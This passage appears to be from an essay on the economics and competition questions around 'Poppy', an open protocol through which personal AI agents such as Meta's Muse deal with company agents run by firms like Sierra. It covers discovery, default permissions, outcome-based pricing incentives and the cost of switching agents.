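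The protocol's openness only partly protects against control over discovery. Each company publishes its own file on its own website, so there is no central register whose owner could charge for listings. But an agent fetches the file only after it has decided which shop to visit. Web pages are also free to publish, and search engines have earned fortunes by deciding which ones people see first. Similarly, a shop might one day pay Meta for a place among the three that Muse considers when someone wants a warm jacket, and even a perfectly open protocol wouldn't prevent that.

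Default permissions matter because most people accept whatever a page recommends. Neely concludes that "the default effectively becomes the standard". Under Poppy, the company or its platform sets these defaults, not the founders, and the personal agent chooses which permissions to request. The reply is stronger here because a shop that dislikes its platform's defaults can write its own file, if the platform allows it, or move to another platform.

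Large firms see more sessions than small ones. Poppy doesn't send visits through a server that belongs to Sierra or Meta, so neither founder sees everything that happens under the protocol. But Meta sees what Muse does for its users at every company they visit. Sierra's systems handle conversations for hundreds of companies, although its contracts may limit what it can do with them. A new competitor can implement the same protocol and will still see only a few visits a day.

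Sierra's business model gives it another interest. Sierra calls company agents the "digital front door" of a business and charges for outcomes, such as a resolved problem or a paid insurance claim, instead of usage. On 23 November it announced it was raising $1.75 billion at a $30 billion valuation. In a banner on its website, Sierra asks companies whether they are ready for personal agents and offers a whitepaper on the subject.

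Suppose a broadband provider pays Sierra $2 (an invented price) for each problem its company agent resolves, and 10,000 personal agents ask in one month when a technician will arrive. If the company agent answers them, and each answer counts as a resolved problem, the provider owes Sierra $20,000. If the personal agents get the time from the provider's own API, the provider owes Sierra nothing. Sierra would therefore have a financial reason to recommend conversation over an API, even for a question that needs only a date and an hour.

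However, the provider can see the bill, and Poppy lets it list an API instead. Charging for outcomes also benefits the provider, which doesn't pay for long conversations that solve nothing.

The user isn't part of that contract. Sierra's examples of outcomes include "a subscriber saved", so when Atlas tries to cancel a subscription through a company's Sierra agent, Sierra may be paid only if the user stays. That could be fine if the user accepts a better price, but it also gives Sierra a reason to make leaving harder.

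Neely also worries about companies that never pay anyone a fee. Customers may come to think of Muse as the place where they buy jackets, while the shop only packs and posts them. The shop can then lose profit even though Poppy costs it nothing. Poppy gives the shop some protection, because customers sign in with the shop and the shop keeps the account.

Users' main check on an agent's maker is their freedom to switch agents. Any shop that supports Poppy can accept a replacement for Muse. But the permissions a user has given Muse apply only to Muse, so someone who has connected it to 20 companies has to sign in 20 times to connect its successor, and should also revoke Muse's access at each one. Many people would put that off, so a safe way to transfer permissions between agents would do more for competition than adding another hundred partners.
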